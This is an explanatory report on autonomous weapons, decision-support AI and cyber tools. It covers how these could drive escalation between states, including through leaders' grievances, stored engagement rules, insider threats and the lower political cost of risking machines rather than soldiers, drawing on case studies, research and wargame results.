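# Autonomous weapons and the risk of escalation between states with advanced digital arsenals

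## What autonomous weapons, digital arsenals and escalation are

An autonomous weapon can, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. Since around 1980, warships have carried guns that shoot down incoming missiles on their own. A newer development is a computing module that costs a few hundred dollars and can steer a small drone towards whatever its makers trained it to recognise. Russia and Ukraine are both testing such drones in their war.

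Armed forces use these weapons alongside software that advises commanders and tools for breaking into an enemy's computers. The three make up a state's digital arsenal. The main worry is escalation, a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict. Machines may act faster than leaders can think, and a state under attack may be unable to tell whether anybody on the other side ordered the attack. How serious the worry is depends a good deal on what the weapons do and who controls them, and governments do not agree on which weapons count as autonomous.

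### Why states disagree on the definition

Diplomats have argued for more than a decade about what they call lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty whose members decide by consensus. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026), a chapter in the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook, describes two long disputes, each over a single word.

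One disputed word is "lethal", which China, Israel, Russia and the United States insist on keeping because it appears in the group's mandate. Most other states want to remove it, arguing that lethality depends on how someone uses a weapon and that the word could leave a loophole for systems that injure people or destroy objects. *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, published by Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament organisation that follows the talks, gives a longer list of states that favour the word, including India, Japan, South Korea and Ukraine. Several states on that list make or use the weapons in question.

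The other disputed word is "identify". India, Japan and Singapore favour a definition that covers only systems able to identify possible targets, select one and engage it. They say that without identification in the definition, the talks would end up covering guided missiles. New Zealand, Panama, Switzerland and the United Kingdom answer that selecting a target already includes identifying it, so the extra word can only narrow the category. For example, if a surveillance aircraft marks ten vehicles as tanks and a missile then picks one, a strict reader could say that the missile identified nothing and so falls outside the rules. Bruun and colleagues think states' interests lie behind these technical disputes, because the definition determines which weapons a future agreement could cover.

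National definitions differ even more. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons counts a weapon as autonomous even if an operator can override it, so a ship's automatic gun qualifies. France has reserved the term for systems that can change their own rules of operation, which excludes such a gun.

The treaty's 128 members reached consensus on a text on the night of 4 September 2026, as Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026) reported. The draft circulated the day before kept "lethal" and all three verbs from the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the working document of the treaty's expert group, so the narrower option survived on both points. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants strict new rules, but in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) it called the July draft's definition workable and urged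 states not to narrow it. In November the members agreed to spend two years developing some kind of instrument, according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026).

### How much a person still does

Some weapons require a person to approve every attack. The American MQ-9 Reaper drone flies without a pilot on board, but it is not an autonomous weapon, because its crew watch its video from a ground station, choose the target and release the missile.

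Other weapons attack unless a person stops them. In the automatic mode of the Phalanx gun on American warships, the radar detects a fast object, the computer calculates from its speed and course whether it threatens the ship, and the gun fires at threats unless a sailor intervenes. This veto is useful only if the sailor has time to use it, and a missile flying near the speed of sound covers five kilometres in about fifteen seconds.

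Some autonomous weapons operate without human involvement after activation. Israel's Harpy, which dates from the 1990s, is a drone with a warhead. Its crew launch it towards an area where they expect enemy air defences. It circles, searches for radar signals that match types stored in its memory, and dives on the source without an operator confirming the target.

Specialists call these arrangements human "in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop". American policy allows all three, requiring only designs that let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment".

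The most common AI-equipped drones in Ukraine are close to being autonomous weapons. A pilot chooses each target on a video screen, then software locks on and steers the drone over the last stretch, so jamming the radio link no longer protects the target. A drone with a camera and computer good enough to follow a vehicle may need little more than different software to choose the vehicle too.

### Decision-support systems and cyber tools

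A decision-support system analyses information or proposes actions and leaves the formal decision to a person. The main American one, the Maven Smart System, gathers intelligence and suggests targets for people to approve. Others address larger questions, such as whether an enemy is about to attack. *Computer says, “war”* (Erskine and Miller, 2026), an article on how AI may enter the decision to go to war, cites reports that the consultancy Rhombus Power has tested such tools and that contractors working with US special forces have tested one on Taliban attacks.

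Companies now also offer commercial language models for the same work. Erskine and Miller recount that in late 2024 Anthropic made its Claude models available to US defence and intelligence agencies through the data company Palantir, Meta opened its Llama models to US national security agencies, and OpenAI formed a partnership with the weapons maker Anduril. OpenAI had dropped its general ban on military uses in January 2024, but kept a ban on using its models to develop weapons. Google dropped its pledge against using AI for weapons in February 2025.

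Offensive cyber tools are programs that enter another state's computers to disrupt or destroy something. They can be autonomous in much the same sense as a drone. Stuxnet, which came to light in 2010, damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges. It copied itself from machine to machine, checked each for a particular arrangement of industrial controllers, and did its damage only where it found one. Most analysts attribute it to the United States and Israel, neither of which has officially claimed it. Because such tools work best in secret, outsiders know far less about any state's cyber tools than about its drones.

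### What states field in 2025 and 2026

Russia and Ukraine offer the most evidence, because each side recovers the other's wreckage. By January 2026 both were fielding drones that could sometimes complete the last seconds of an attack on their own, according to Newser's *Ukraine's AI-Driven Drones* (2026), which summarizes New York Times reporting. Chiu's *Germany Finances 50,000 US-Ukrainian FPV Drones for Ukraine* (2026) reports that Germany agreed in July 2026 to pay for 50,000 Ukrainian drones carrying targeting software from the American firm Auterion.

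Full autonomy is at an earlier stage. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), another summary of New York Times reporting, says that both sides have used machine vision at scale only to lock onto targets that an operator had already chosen. According to Ukraine, Russia has been testing drones that choose their own targets around the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia since May 2026. Ukraine is running its own tests in Crimea. In August 2026, Ukrainian intelligence also found an Nvidia Jetson Orin, the module used in the Russian test drones, inside a new Russian cruise missile. The chip alone is weak evidence that the missile chooses its own targets, because it is a general-purpose computer for robots and could be helping the missile navigate.

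The United States has the Phalanx and Maven in service and plans a separate Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027. Israel has the Harpy and the Trophy system, which shoots at rockets approaching a tank, and its forces used software that recommended targets in Gaza. China paraded uncrewed submarines and combat aircraft in Beijing in September 2025, and critics accused it in 2019 of exporting drones that could attack without human oversight. It has not made public how much its own forces let such machines decide, which leaves a large gap in what is known.

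### Which autonomous attacks are documented

Automatic defences fire at missiles and rockets without waiting for a person, which nobody disputes. The debate is about attacks on people and the ground they occupy.

The evidence for the first famous case of a killing by an autonomous weapon is weak. In March 2021 a United Nations panel of experts on Libya reported that forces there had used the Kargu-2, a small Turkish attack drone, against retreating fighters in 2020. The panel wrote that such weapons could attack without a data link to an operator. News reports described this as the first killing by an autonomous drone, but the panel did not establish that the drones were in autonomous mode during the attacks, and it named no one they had killed. The manufacturer, STM, said that an operator has to order each attack.

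A Ukrainian case would be much clearer, if true. In June 2026 New Scientist reported that a test two years earlier had sent fully autonomous drones to destroy anything in a given area, according to the summary in the Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026). The ten drones supposedly killed "a couple" of Russian soldiers. Small Wars Journal (2026) traces the claim to one drone developer, Alexander Kokhanovskyy. Kyiv has not confirmed it and officially says it fields no such systems. Because a developer has an interest in people believing that his industry's products work, the case remains disputed for now.

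The best evidence comes from Zaporizhzhia, where a Russian Molniya drone exploded near a gas station on 6 July 2026 and killed a 19-year-old student and two men. Meduza lists the reasons to think no one was steering it. It flew in a group of about six drones that transmitted no radio signals and carried cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. Its computer was unencrypted, so investigators could read the terrain images it used to navigate and the code specifying which kinds of object it would attack. Operators had apparently sent it to that gas station and left it to pick its final target there, probably propane tanks. It never reached them because, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), it failed to get around a building. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies,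 an American think tank, called the attack the first documented case of a Russian autonomous drone killing civilians.

"Documented" seems fair, though the investigators were Ukrainian and the wreckage that New York Times reporters photographed came from two other drones in the same attack. The case also revives the dispute over definitions, because people selected the target if it was the gas station, but the software selected it if it was a propane tank.

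### Escalation, by choice and otherwise

The usual picture of escalation comes from *On Escalation*, a 1965 book by the American nuclear strategist Herman Kahn. It describes a ladder of 44 rungs. The lowest is an "ostensible crisis", in which governments hint that a dispute could become serious. Rung 5 is a show of force, and rung 12 is a large conventional war. The highest is "spasm or insensate war", in which both sides fire everything they have. Six thresholds divide the ladder, including the one before open nuclear use. They matter because both sides can see them, so a state that crosses one knows that its opponent will treat the conflict differently afterwards.

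The escalation ladder fits a contest in which two governments escalate deliberately and roughly agree on what counts as each step. Much escalation happens differently, and strategists distinguish three kinds.

Kahn mostly had deliberate escalation in mind. In 1965, for example, the United States began a sustained bombing campaign against North Vietnam, intending to increase the pressure until Hanoi gave in.

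Inadvertent escalation occurs when one side deliberately takes an action that it does not expect the other side to see as escalatory. In October 1950, American-led forces in Korea crossed the 38th parallel and advanced towards the Chinese border. American leaders had persuaded themselves that China would stay out of the war, but Chinese leaders saw the advance as a threat to their country and sent in hundreds of thousands of soldiers.

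Accidental escalation follows from an act that nobody in authority intended. In August 1940 German bombers went off course at night and hit central London, against Hitler's orders. Churchill sent bombers to Berlin in response, and in September Germany made London its main target. Historians disagree about how much the stray bombs mattered, since Germany had other reasons for the change.

Autonomous weapons do not fit neatly into these categories. Suppose a commander deliberately launches a drone and its software, working as designed, attacks something the commander would have spared. Whether the result counts as inadvertent or accidental depends on whether one looks at the launch, which was deliberate, or the attack, which nobody intended. The victim sees only the attack and may well assume that it was deliberate.

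The security dilemma, a term the political scientist John Herz introduced in 1950, helps explain how states can move towards war without wanting it. One state's defensive measures look threatening to another and provoke countermeasures. The dilemma is worst where defensive and offensive weapons look alike. Autonomy probably aggravates this because much of it lies in software, which satellite images cannot show. Ukrainian investigators had to open up a crashed drone and read its code to learn what it would attack.

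Strategic stability is a condition in which no state feels pressure to strike first, even in a crisis. Between nuclear powers, it depends largely on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. If each side is sure it could still retaliate, neither gains much by striking first. Stability weakens when a government starts to fear that it will lose the means to respond if it waits.

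### Two routes into a decision to use force

Most writing on military AI concerns how machines fight once a war has begun. Erskine and Miller instead distinguish two ways AI could affect the decision to start one.

The first is automated self-defence, in which a state authorises a system to respond to certain threats and the response itself amounts to a resort to force. Examples are autonomous submarines or aircraft from two countries that meet and react to each other, and a program that responds to a cyber attack by itself. In such cases a government has in effect let a machine start a conflict, perhaps without thinking of it that way.

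The second is decision support, in which the system predicts what an adversary will do or recommends a course of action. People still decide whether to fight, though some of the staff who used to advise them may no longer be involved. The danger is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Erskine and Miller expect fluent language models to make this bias worse, because leaders may mistake a statistical prediction for considered judgment or find it convenient to blame the software.

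They call a more direct role for AI in these decisions "imminent and inevitable". The tests and company agreements they cite show that armed forces want such tools and are getting them, but not that a government has yet gone to war on an AI system's advice, so "inevitable" is a forecast. Both routes can also occur in a single crisis, for example if a decision-support system warns of an attack and a commander who believes the warning switches on the automatic defences.

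## How a personal or political grievance can become an automated attack

When a leader orders an attack over a grievance, ministers and commanders usually turn the order into a plan, staff officers pass it on, and a crew carries it out. Any of them can ask questions, stall or refuse. Software can replace some of these people, and it also lets a leader set an attack in motion long before anyone knows when it will happen.

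Some grievances are personal, such as an insult, a public humiliation, or an attack on a leader or a leader's family. Others are political, such as unrest at home, a feud between factions or a claim to territory. In practice the two mix. In April 1993 Kuwait arrested more than a dozen people over a plot to kill the former US president George H. W. Bush with a car bomb. President Clinton, who had no family tie to Bush, treated the plot as an attack on the United States and later fired missiles at Baghdad in response. Nine years later, while making the case against Saddam Hussein, President George W. Bush reminded an audience that Saddam had tried to kill his father. Nobody can say how much this personal grievance influenced his decision to invade Iraq in 2003, because he also gave political reasons.

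### Whether leaders' motives affect the use of force

Motives are hard to study because leaders rarely admit to spite, and an angry president may simply face worse enemies than a calm one. Researchers therefore often look at traits that leaders acquired before taking office.

*Honor and War* (Dafoe and Caughey, 2016) used the region where American presidents grew up as a proxy for their concern for reputation. The South has a well-studied culture of honour, in which people care a great deal about being known for not backing down. In a 1996 experiment by the psychologists Dov Cohen, Richard Nisbett and colleagues, an accomplice bumped into male students at the University of Michigan and insulted them. Cortisol, a stress hormone, rose by 79% in the insulted Southerners and 33% in the insulted Northerners.

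Dafoe and Caughey looked for a similar difference in how presidents handled conflicts from 1816 to 2010 that involved a threat, show or use of force. Their data covered 36 presidents, 11 of them Southern, and 215 disputes between the United States and one other country, according to ScienceBlog's *U.S. presidents from the South more likely to use force*. They matched disputes under Southern presidents with comparable ones under other presidents, then calculated how often chance would produce differences as large as the ones they found. Disputes under Southern presidents were twice as likely to involve the use of force, lasted twice as long on average, and were three times as likely to end in an American victory.

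With only eleven presidents, one or two could account for much of the difference, although Dafoe and Caughey report that other features of Southern presidencies do not seem to explain it. Caring about one's reputation also differs from bearing a grudge, because a president might respond to an insult without anger, to discourage the next one.

Leaders' personalities provide a second line of evidence. *Looking Like a Winner* (Harden, 2023) argues that highly narcissistic leaders leave a war only once they feel they have won, because any other outcome would damage their self-image. Harden compared the 19 US presidents who served between 1897 and 2009. The eight with above-average narcissism scores spent an average of 613 days at war, and the other eleven averaged 136 days (Grabmeier, 2022, *US presidential narcissism linked to longer wars*). The link held when Harden accounted for other influences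 on the length of wars. This study and Dafoe and Caughey's are not fully independent, however, because Lyndon Johnson, who escalated the Vietnam War, was both a Southerner and, in historians' ratings, one of the most narcissistic presidents.

Research on other countries has found a similar pattern. Among more than 2,500 heads of state between 1875 and 2004, former rebels and leaders who had served in the military without seeing combat were the most likely to start armed disputes and wars.

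A leader's temper matters less if others can restrain it. In *Strongmen and Straw Men*, Weeks (2012) compared how often different kinds of dictatorship started international conflicts. In some, a party elite or a group of officers can punish a leader for a foolish war, but in personalist regimes, where one ruler holds power, nobody can reliably do so. The route to power in personalist regimes also tends to favour people who are comfortable with force. Weeks found that personalist regimes and military juntas were more belligerent than democracies, while civilian regimes with powerful elites were no more belligerent overall. However, dangerous surroundings may produce both the regime and the conflict. Military rule arises more often in countries whose neighbours threaten their territory, and the statistical link between military dictatorship and starting disputes disappears after accounting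 for such rivalries.

None of this work isolates revenge. In *‘Blunt Not the Heart, Enrage It’*, McDermott, Lopez and Hatemi (2017) theorize that people evolved to enjoy striking back because a reputation for vengeance discourages attackers. The avenger wants the other side to suffer, and deterrence is a by-product. They distinguish this from tit-for-tat retaliation, which can be calm and proportionate. Their theory would explain why threats of nuclear retaliation are believable even though retaliating would save nobody. It is based on research into primates and human psychology, and they do not test it on leaders' decisions.

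Together, these studies make it likely that who leads a country affects how readily it fights and for how long. They do not show that an insult alone has started a modern war.

### Starting a fight abroad to escape trouble at home

The diversionary-war hypothesis holds that leaders in political trouble provoke foreign conflicts to distract the public or rally it behind them. The usual example is Argentina's invasion of the Falkland Islands in April 1982. The military junta faced an economic crisis, and crowds who had protested against it days earlier cheered the landing. But the junta decided to invade on 26 March, four days before the largest protest, and planning had begun the previous December. Argentina had also claimed the islands since the nineteenth century, so trouble at home may have affected the timing of the invasion more than its aim.

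Statistical studies of the hypothesis have disagreed for decades. One difficulty is that foreign governments can see when a leader is desperate and may avoid giving that leader a pretext. Personality could matter too. Harden (2020), in *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff*, suggests that most leaders who want a diversion pick an easy opponent, while narcissistic ones prefer to take on a high-status state alone.

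AI might add to the temptation if it causes mass unemployment or other upheaval. Zachary Burdette, Karl Mueller, Jim Mitre and Lily Hoak of RAND, an American research institute, considered this in *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War*, which the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists published in 2025. They doubt that this or any of their other five pathways would directly trigger a major war. Leaders tend to manage crises once they are in them, nuclear weapons discourage aggression, and institutions and human oversight add further restraint. This seems right for major wars, but it is less reassuring about a single drone strike, which costs far less and which a leader may expect to keep small.

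A quarrel with the opposition in parliament may have led a South Korean president to send military drones over the capital of nuclear-armed North Korea. In October 2024 the North complained that South Korean drones had scattered leaflets over Pyongyang. In November 2025 a special prosecutor charged the former president, Yoon Suk Yeol, over those flights, alleging that he wanted to provoke the North to justify imposing martial law on his opponents at home. Yoon denied wrongdoing. The drones were unarmed, and the North did not attack.

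### What the people in between can do

South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on 3 December 2024, and soldiers went to the parliament building. The commander of the special forces later testified that Yoon had told him to drag lawmakers out and that he had not obeyed. Lawmakers voted the decree down within about three hours. The Constitutional Court, which removed Yoon from office in April 2025, partly credited that vote to soldiers and police who had carried out their orders half-heartedly.

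A half-hearted soldier can walk slowly, misunderstand an instruction or wait for a second call without openly refusing. Such reluctance is hard to reproduce in software, and a drone with a valid command and a working battery takes off. Its designers could program it to refuse some commands, but they would have to foresee which ones it should refuse.

Officials have sometimes tried to create a check on a leader's orders in advance. In the last weeks of Richard Nixon's presidency in 1974, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger was worried about Nixon's state of mind and told military leaders to check with him before acting on any unusual order from the White House. The story rests mostly on Schlesinger's own account, no written instruction has been found, and it is unclear whether he had the legal authority to interfere. Nixon resigned without giving such an order, so nobody knows if the arrangement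 would have worked. It depended on the order having to reach people who could telephone Schlesinger.

Delaying an attack can be as useful as refusing to carry it out. About ten weeks passed between the plot against Bush and the American strike on 26 June 1993, which gave the FBI and CIA time to question suspects and compare the bomb with earlier Iraqi devices. Clinton then chose a limited target, the headquarters of Iraqi intelligence, and timed the attack for the middle of the night, when few people would be there. Even so, some of the 23 cruise missiles went astray, and Iraq reported eight civilian deaths. The extra time also didn't guarantee that officials got the facts right, and the journalist Seymour Hersh later argued that the evidence against Iraq was weak.

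A leader can also skip most of that delay without any automation. On 31 July 2025 Dmitry Medvedev, a former Russian president who had been trading insults with Donald Trump online, reminded Trump of "Dead Hand", a Soviet-built system for nuclear retaliation after the country's leaders are dead. The next day Trump announced that he had ordered two nuclear submarines to "the appropriate regions". He did not say whether they were nuclear-armed or only nuclear-powered, and outsiders could not confirm that any submarine had moved. The Kremlin played the announcement down, and Trump met Vladimir Putin in Alaska two weeks later. The episode is good evidence that a personal exchange can prompt a military announcement within a day. The submarine crews would still have needed a separate order to fire, so it does little to show that such exchanges lead to attacks.

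Advisers can also restrain a leader, and AI might remove that restraint without controlling any weapons. A minister who doubts a plan may resign or leak it. A leader who finds such people tiresome can ask a language model instead and rephrase the question until the answer suits. Slovic and Lin (2026) warn in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that existing systems could amplify people's blind spots while flooding them with information during a crisis. Speed makes this worse. Biddle (2026), citing CNN, reports in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* that an American military analyst used a language model that spring to write a report about a Chinese ship supposedly carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and US forces quickly prepared to intercept it. No grievance has been reported in that case, but a leader who already wanted to hurt China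 would have had little reason to question the analyst's report.

The largest change may be that a leader needs fewer people to carry out an attack. A ruler who wants to attack a neighbour with infantry must persuade or frighten thousands of soldiers, and a few hundred refusals can spoil the plan. Autonomous weapons still need people to build, arm, launch and repair them, but one team can launch many weapons and may never see the target, so the leader needs the loyalty of a much smaller group. The leader also has fewer bereaved families to answer to, because fewer soldiers are at risk.

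### Rules set in advance

Armed forces have long used standing orders. A sentry who is allowed to shoot intruders still has to judge whether someone at the fence is an intruder or a lost child. When software applies the order, people make most of that judgment earlier, when they set where and when the weapon may attack, what kinds of target it may hit and what triggers an attack. The code of the Russian drone in Zaporizhzhia included such choices.

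A rule like this stores the intention of the person who set it. The software applies the rule the same way whether that person was angry, frightened or sensibly cautious, and it keeps doing so after the feeling has passed, unless someone changes the rule or it has an expiry date.

The landmine is the simplest weapon that attacks when its victim meets a condition somebody set earlier, but the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons exempts mines. Mines from Cambodia's wars of the 1970s to 1990s still kill and injure people every year, although the governments and guerrilla armies that laid most of them no longer exist.

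Mines also helped start a war between Thailand and Cambodia in 2025. Both countries claim some of the same land along their border, a dispute that goes back to colonial maps. In June, a personal quarrel made it worse. Hun Sen, Cambodia's former prime minister and the father of the current one, had been a friend of the Thai politician Thaksin Shinawatra for decades. A recording of Hun Sen's private call with Thaksin's daughter Paetongtarn, then Thailand's prime minister, became public, and the scandal led to her removal from office. In July, two mine explosions injured Thai soldiers on patrol. Thailand accused Cambodia of planting new mines, while Cambodia said they were left over from its old wars. Fighting broke out the day after the second explosion, lasted five days and killed dozens of people.

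It is uncertain how much the family quarrel mattered, because the border dispute and nationalism on both sides would have been dangerous anyway. The argument over the mines is more instructive, because the explosion was the same whether the mine was new, and so a hostile act by the current Cambodian government, or old and left over from somebody else's war. Software could at least record who set a rule and when, but the victim would need to see that record and trust it.

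Governments know that a stored order can remain in force after the reasons for it are gone. A new British prime minister writes letters telling the commanders of the country's nuclear-armed submarines what to do if an attack destroys the government. Officials destroy the letters unread when that prime minister leaves office, so that commanders don't act on a former prime minister's instructions. The commanders can also interpret the letters in light of what has happened. Someone would have to design an automated rule to expire when a leader leaves office and to let a person judge how it applies to the circumstances.

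A government might have a reason to make retaliation impossible to call off. McDermott and colleagues point out that deterrence does not need a vengeful leader if the policy makes retaliation certain, automatic, irreversible and disproportionate. An enemy who knows that nobody can stop the response has more reason to hold back. In 2023 War on the Rocks, an American online defence magazine, described handing nuclear launch decisions to machines as dangerous but potentially stabilising, for much the same reason. But nobody can correct a policy that nobody can cancel, and it deters only enemies who know about it. McDermott and colleagues cite the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union has built a doomsday device but not yet told anyone about it.

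### A hypothetical case from insult to attack

In this invented case, countries A and B both claim a reef, and A patrols it with armed drones. When a drone detects one of B's naval vessels within five kilometres, it alerts a duty officer, who decides what to do.

In March, state television in B mocks A's president over the death of his daughter. The next morning he tells his defence minister that B's sailors will pay for it the next time they come near the reef. The minister does not want a war and offers what sounds like a compromise. A will not strike now, but from this week its drones will attack any B naval vessel that comes within five kilometres with its weapons radar on. A military lawyer approves the change because it looks like self-defence. A technician changes two settings in a few minutes.

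By October the two governments are discussing trade again. The president no longer mentions the broadcast, and the minister has retired. One foggy night a patrol boat from B goes to help a fishing boat that is drifting towards the reef. The patrol boat's navigation radar has failed, so its crew use the weapons radar to look for the fishing boat. A drone detects a naval vessel with an active weapons radar and kills six sailors within a minute.

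The software worked as designed, and nobody in A chose to attack that night. Under the old arrangement, the duty officer might have heard the distress call and not attacked. About seven months passed between the insult and the attack, but nobody reconsidered because nobody had a decision to make. B's government sees an attack on a rescue mission. If its analysts remember the broadcast, they may conclude, partly correctly, that the president planned the attack as revenge.

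Several people could have stopped this sequence of events. The lawyer could have insisted that the rule expire after thirty days, and the new minister could have asked for a list of the rules in force. In the example, neither did. Serious armed forces do review their rules of engagement, so the least plausible part of the example is that a software setting would escape such a review. It would be more likely to escape if it sounded defensive and had caused no trouble for months.

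### Insiders and small groups

People other than heads of state have grievances too. On 4 August 2018 two drones carrying explosives blew up near President Nicolás Maduro while he spoke at a military parade in Caracas. Maduro was unhurt, and the government said that seven soldiers were injured. A little-known group claimed responsibility and described itself as soldiers and civilians opposed to Maduro. The drones were commercial models, and people steered them.

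On 7 November 2021, three armed drones attacked the Baghdad home of Iraq's prime minister, Mustafa al-Kadhimi. Guards shot down two, and the third injured several people and left al-Kadhimi with minor wounds. Two days earlier, security forces had clashed with supporters of Iran-backed parties who were protesting the parties' election losses, and at least one protester had died. Suspicion fell on militias linked to those parties, but no one claimed the attack.

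Both attacks grew out of political grievances, needed only a handful of people and failed. Jamming or gunfire can stop a piloted drone, and a nervous pilot can miss. Autonomy would reduce the risk of failure from jamming or nerves and let attackers be far away when the drone struck. The computing hardware is also cheap. But autonomy would not give a small group the information it needs to find a well-protected leader, which is probably the harder part of an attack.

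An insider in a state's armed forces would have better equipment than an outsider. A disgruntled officer with a rifle can do limited damage before others intervene, but one who could change the target list on a fleet of drones might do much more, particularly if every drone received the change in the same update. Armed forces can reduce this risk by requiring two people to approve such changes, as they do for nuclear weapons. No insider attack with autonomous weapons has come to light.

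No one has publicly traced an autonomous attack to a personal grievance. The best-documented attack, in Zaporizhzhia, was part of a long war between states, and the disputed cases in Libya and Ukraine also took place on battlefields. The lack of a known case is weak evidence of safety, because such weapons are new and governments rarely reveal how they configured a weapon or why a leader wanted it used.

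### Replies to the argument

Some roboticists, notably Ronald Arkin, have argued that machines could behave better in war than people because they feel no anger or fear. The My Lai massacre of March 1968 supports this argument. American soldiers who had lost friends to mines and booby traps killed several hundred unarmed Vietnamese villagers, partly out of revenge, which a machine would not have wanted. But a machine might also lack whatever led Hugh Thompson, an American helicopter pilot, to intervene. He landed between the soldiers and a group of villagers, told his crew to fire on the soldiers if they attacked, and flew the villagers out. Replacing soldiers with machines therefore helps most when the soldiers are the ones who are angry, but if the anger comes from the person who sets the machine's rules, it removes someone who might have objected.

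Software can also enforce limits more consistently than people do. A drone can carry a map of places it must not attack, and a rule can be set to expire. Some American mines already destroy themselves after four hours to fifteen days. In the reef case, a thirty-day limit would have saved the sailors. Such limits are worth building, but they work only if an angry leader cannot have them switched off without the agreement of someone the leader does not control.

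Another reply is that armed forces are reluctant to give up control over weapons. Commanders distrust equipment that might hit their own troops or start a fight at the wrong moment. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* makes a similar case for nuclear weapons, and Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The two countries have no comparable agreement on drones. A military can also lose control through the automated self-defence that Erskine and Miller describe, because it can knowingly approve a defensive rule without foreseeing what will trigger it.

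This reply is most convincing in countries where officers have their own standing and can tell a leader that an order is illegal or stupid. Personalist rulers, whom Weeks found to be unusually belligerent, often weaken their officer corps because they fear a coup. They have good reason to want weapons that need fewer officers, and would then depend heavily on the technicians who run those weapons.

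## How removing soldiers from danger changes the use of force

A government that sends a crewed aircraft near hostile territory may have to explain a dead or captured pilot, whereas losing a drone is usually only a financial loss. This difference could lead governments to use force more often, because they risk less by doing so. It could also lead them to respond more calmly when an enemy destroys one of their machines, making each clash less likely to escalate.

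Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at MIT who also commands a US Air Force reserve squadron, thinks that removing soldiers from danger makes states readier to use force but also weakens the pressure to retaliate. In a talk that Vercesi summarised in *The Remote Revolution* (2026), he called the first effect "moral hazard", an insurance term for people taking more risks when they are protected from the consequences, and the second "escalation control".

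### Why cheaper force may mean more force

The United States carried out more than 400 drone strikes in Pakistan between 2004 and 2018 without being at war with it. American leaders probably would not have sent crewed bombers or commandos on hundreds of raids there. *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) reviews research which found that American presidents, security officials and members of the public are all more willing to support sending drones than crewed aircraft.

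Low risk to soldiers can weaken legal checks too. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 limits how long an American president can keep forces in hostilities without approval from Congress. In 2011 the Obama administration argued that the American part in the air campaign over Libya, which by then included drone strikes, did not count as hostilities, partly because American forces faced little danger of casualties.

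In a standard model of bargaining, which the political scientist James Fearon set out in 1995, lower losses from fighting leave a narrower range of deals that both sides prefer to war. Suppose two states dispute territory worth 100, each would win a war half the time, and each would suffer losses worth 20 from fighting. War is then worth 30 to each side on average (half of 100, minus 20), so both prefer any deal that gives them more than 30. If machines cut those losses to 5, each side holds out for at least 45. A deal is still possible, but a much smaller misjudgment can prevent it. If one side wrongly believes it would win 65% of the time, it now demands at least 60 while the other will concede only 55. With losses of 20, the same mistake would have left many acceptable deals.

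Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) apply the argument to autonomous weapons in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*. Even on the generous assumption that the weapons kill no more civilians than soldiers would, they expect a strong state attacking a weak one to face less protest at home, because fewer of its own people die. The weaker state, unable to inflict casualties on the battlefield, may turn to terrorism or assassination. Small clashes between equally strong states become easier to start, and some may escalate. Because these risks grow as the weapons improve, the researchers want armies to keep a significant number of people on the battlefield. This would keep soldiers in danger so that war stays unattractive, and few governments would want to defend that policy to their soldiers.

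The strength of the effect depends on how much casualties restrain a leader. RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026), a doctoral dissertation, modelled two major powers confronting each other over a third country. It concluded that autonomous weapons could make war more likely by improving the chance of success, reducing the economic cost or increasing the political benefits of fighting, though none of these effects is guaranteed. It also found that robotic weapons had no significant effect on Russian public support for an intervention, while moral arguments mattered most. That finding covers one scenario in one country, but it is a reason not to assume that every public resembles the American one.

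### The wargames

*Game of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2019) tests what happens after a state loses an aircraft. Lin-Greenberg recruited 28 people with military experience for games at MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Harvard in autumn 2017 and randomly assigned them to seven teams of three to five. Each team played the same planning cell at an American air operations centre and had 30 minutes to recommend a response to a senior commander.

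In the scenario, the United States is helping a fictional ally, Dakastan, in a border dispute with its neighbour Katunia. A Katunian missile brings down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft in Dakastan's airspace, and the wreckage falls in Katunia. The scenario was the same for all seven teams, except that four were told the aircraft was an MQ-1 Predator drone and three were told it was an MC-12 Liberty whose crew of four had died.

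| What the teams did or discussed | Lost a drone (4 teams) | Lost a crew (3 teams) |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended military strikes | 0 | 3 |
| Planned to send forces to recover wreckage or remains | 1, only "if easy" | 2 |
| Wanted to weaken Katunia's forces | 0 | 3 |
| Feared unwanted escalation | 4 | 2 |
| Worried about looking weak | 3 | 2 |
| Wanted to punish Katunia | 0 | 2 |

The teams that lost a drone joked about it ("Where do you bury the survivors?"), but they still responded. One moved later flights away from the border. Another proposed condemning Katunia at the United Nations, threatened sanctions and planned to give future drones a fighter escort. An army officer said, "We are not going to war over a Predator," and all of these teams shared that limit.

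An officer on one of the teams that lost a crew announced that "the gloves are off". Even so, these teams tried to limit the damage. One spent much of its half hour arguing over whether to move forces into position first, strike one missile site or destroy a whole company of them, and chose to strike the single site.

If the type of aircraft had made no difference, there would have been only a 1 in 35 chance that the three teams that chose strikes were the same three that lost a crew. The difference between the groups is therefore probably not luck, but its size is much less certain. Even if each team that lost a drone had a 30% chance of choosing a strike, all four would still hold back about a quarter of the time.

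A follow-up survey of 158 American military officers helped make up for the small sample. The officers read a similar story and chose one of five responses, ranging from no action to a limited airstrike on the missile site. On average, they chose milder responses when the aircraft was a drone. This held even when the pilot of the crewed aircraft was rescued or captured, so deaths alone cannot explain the difference.

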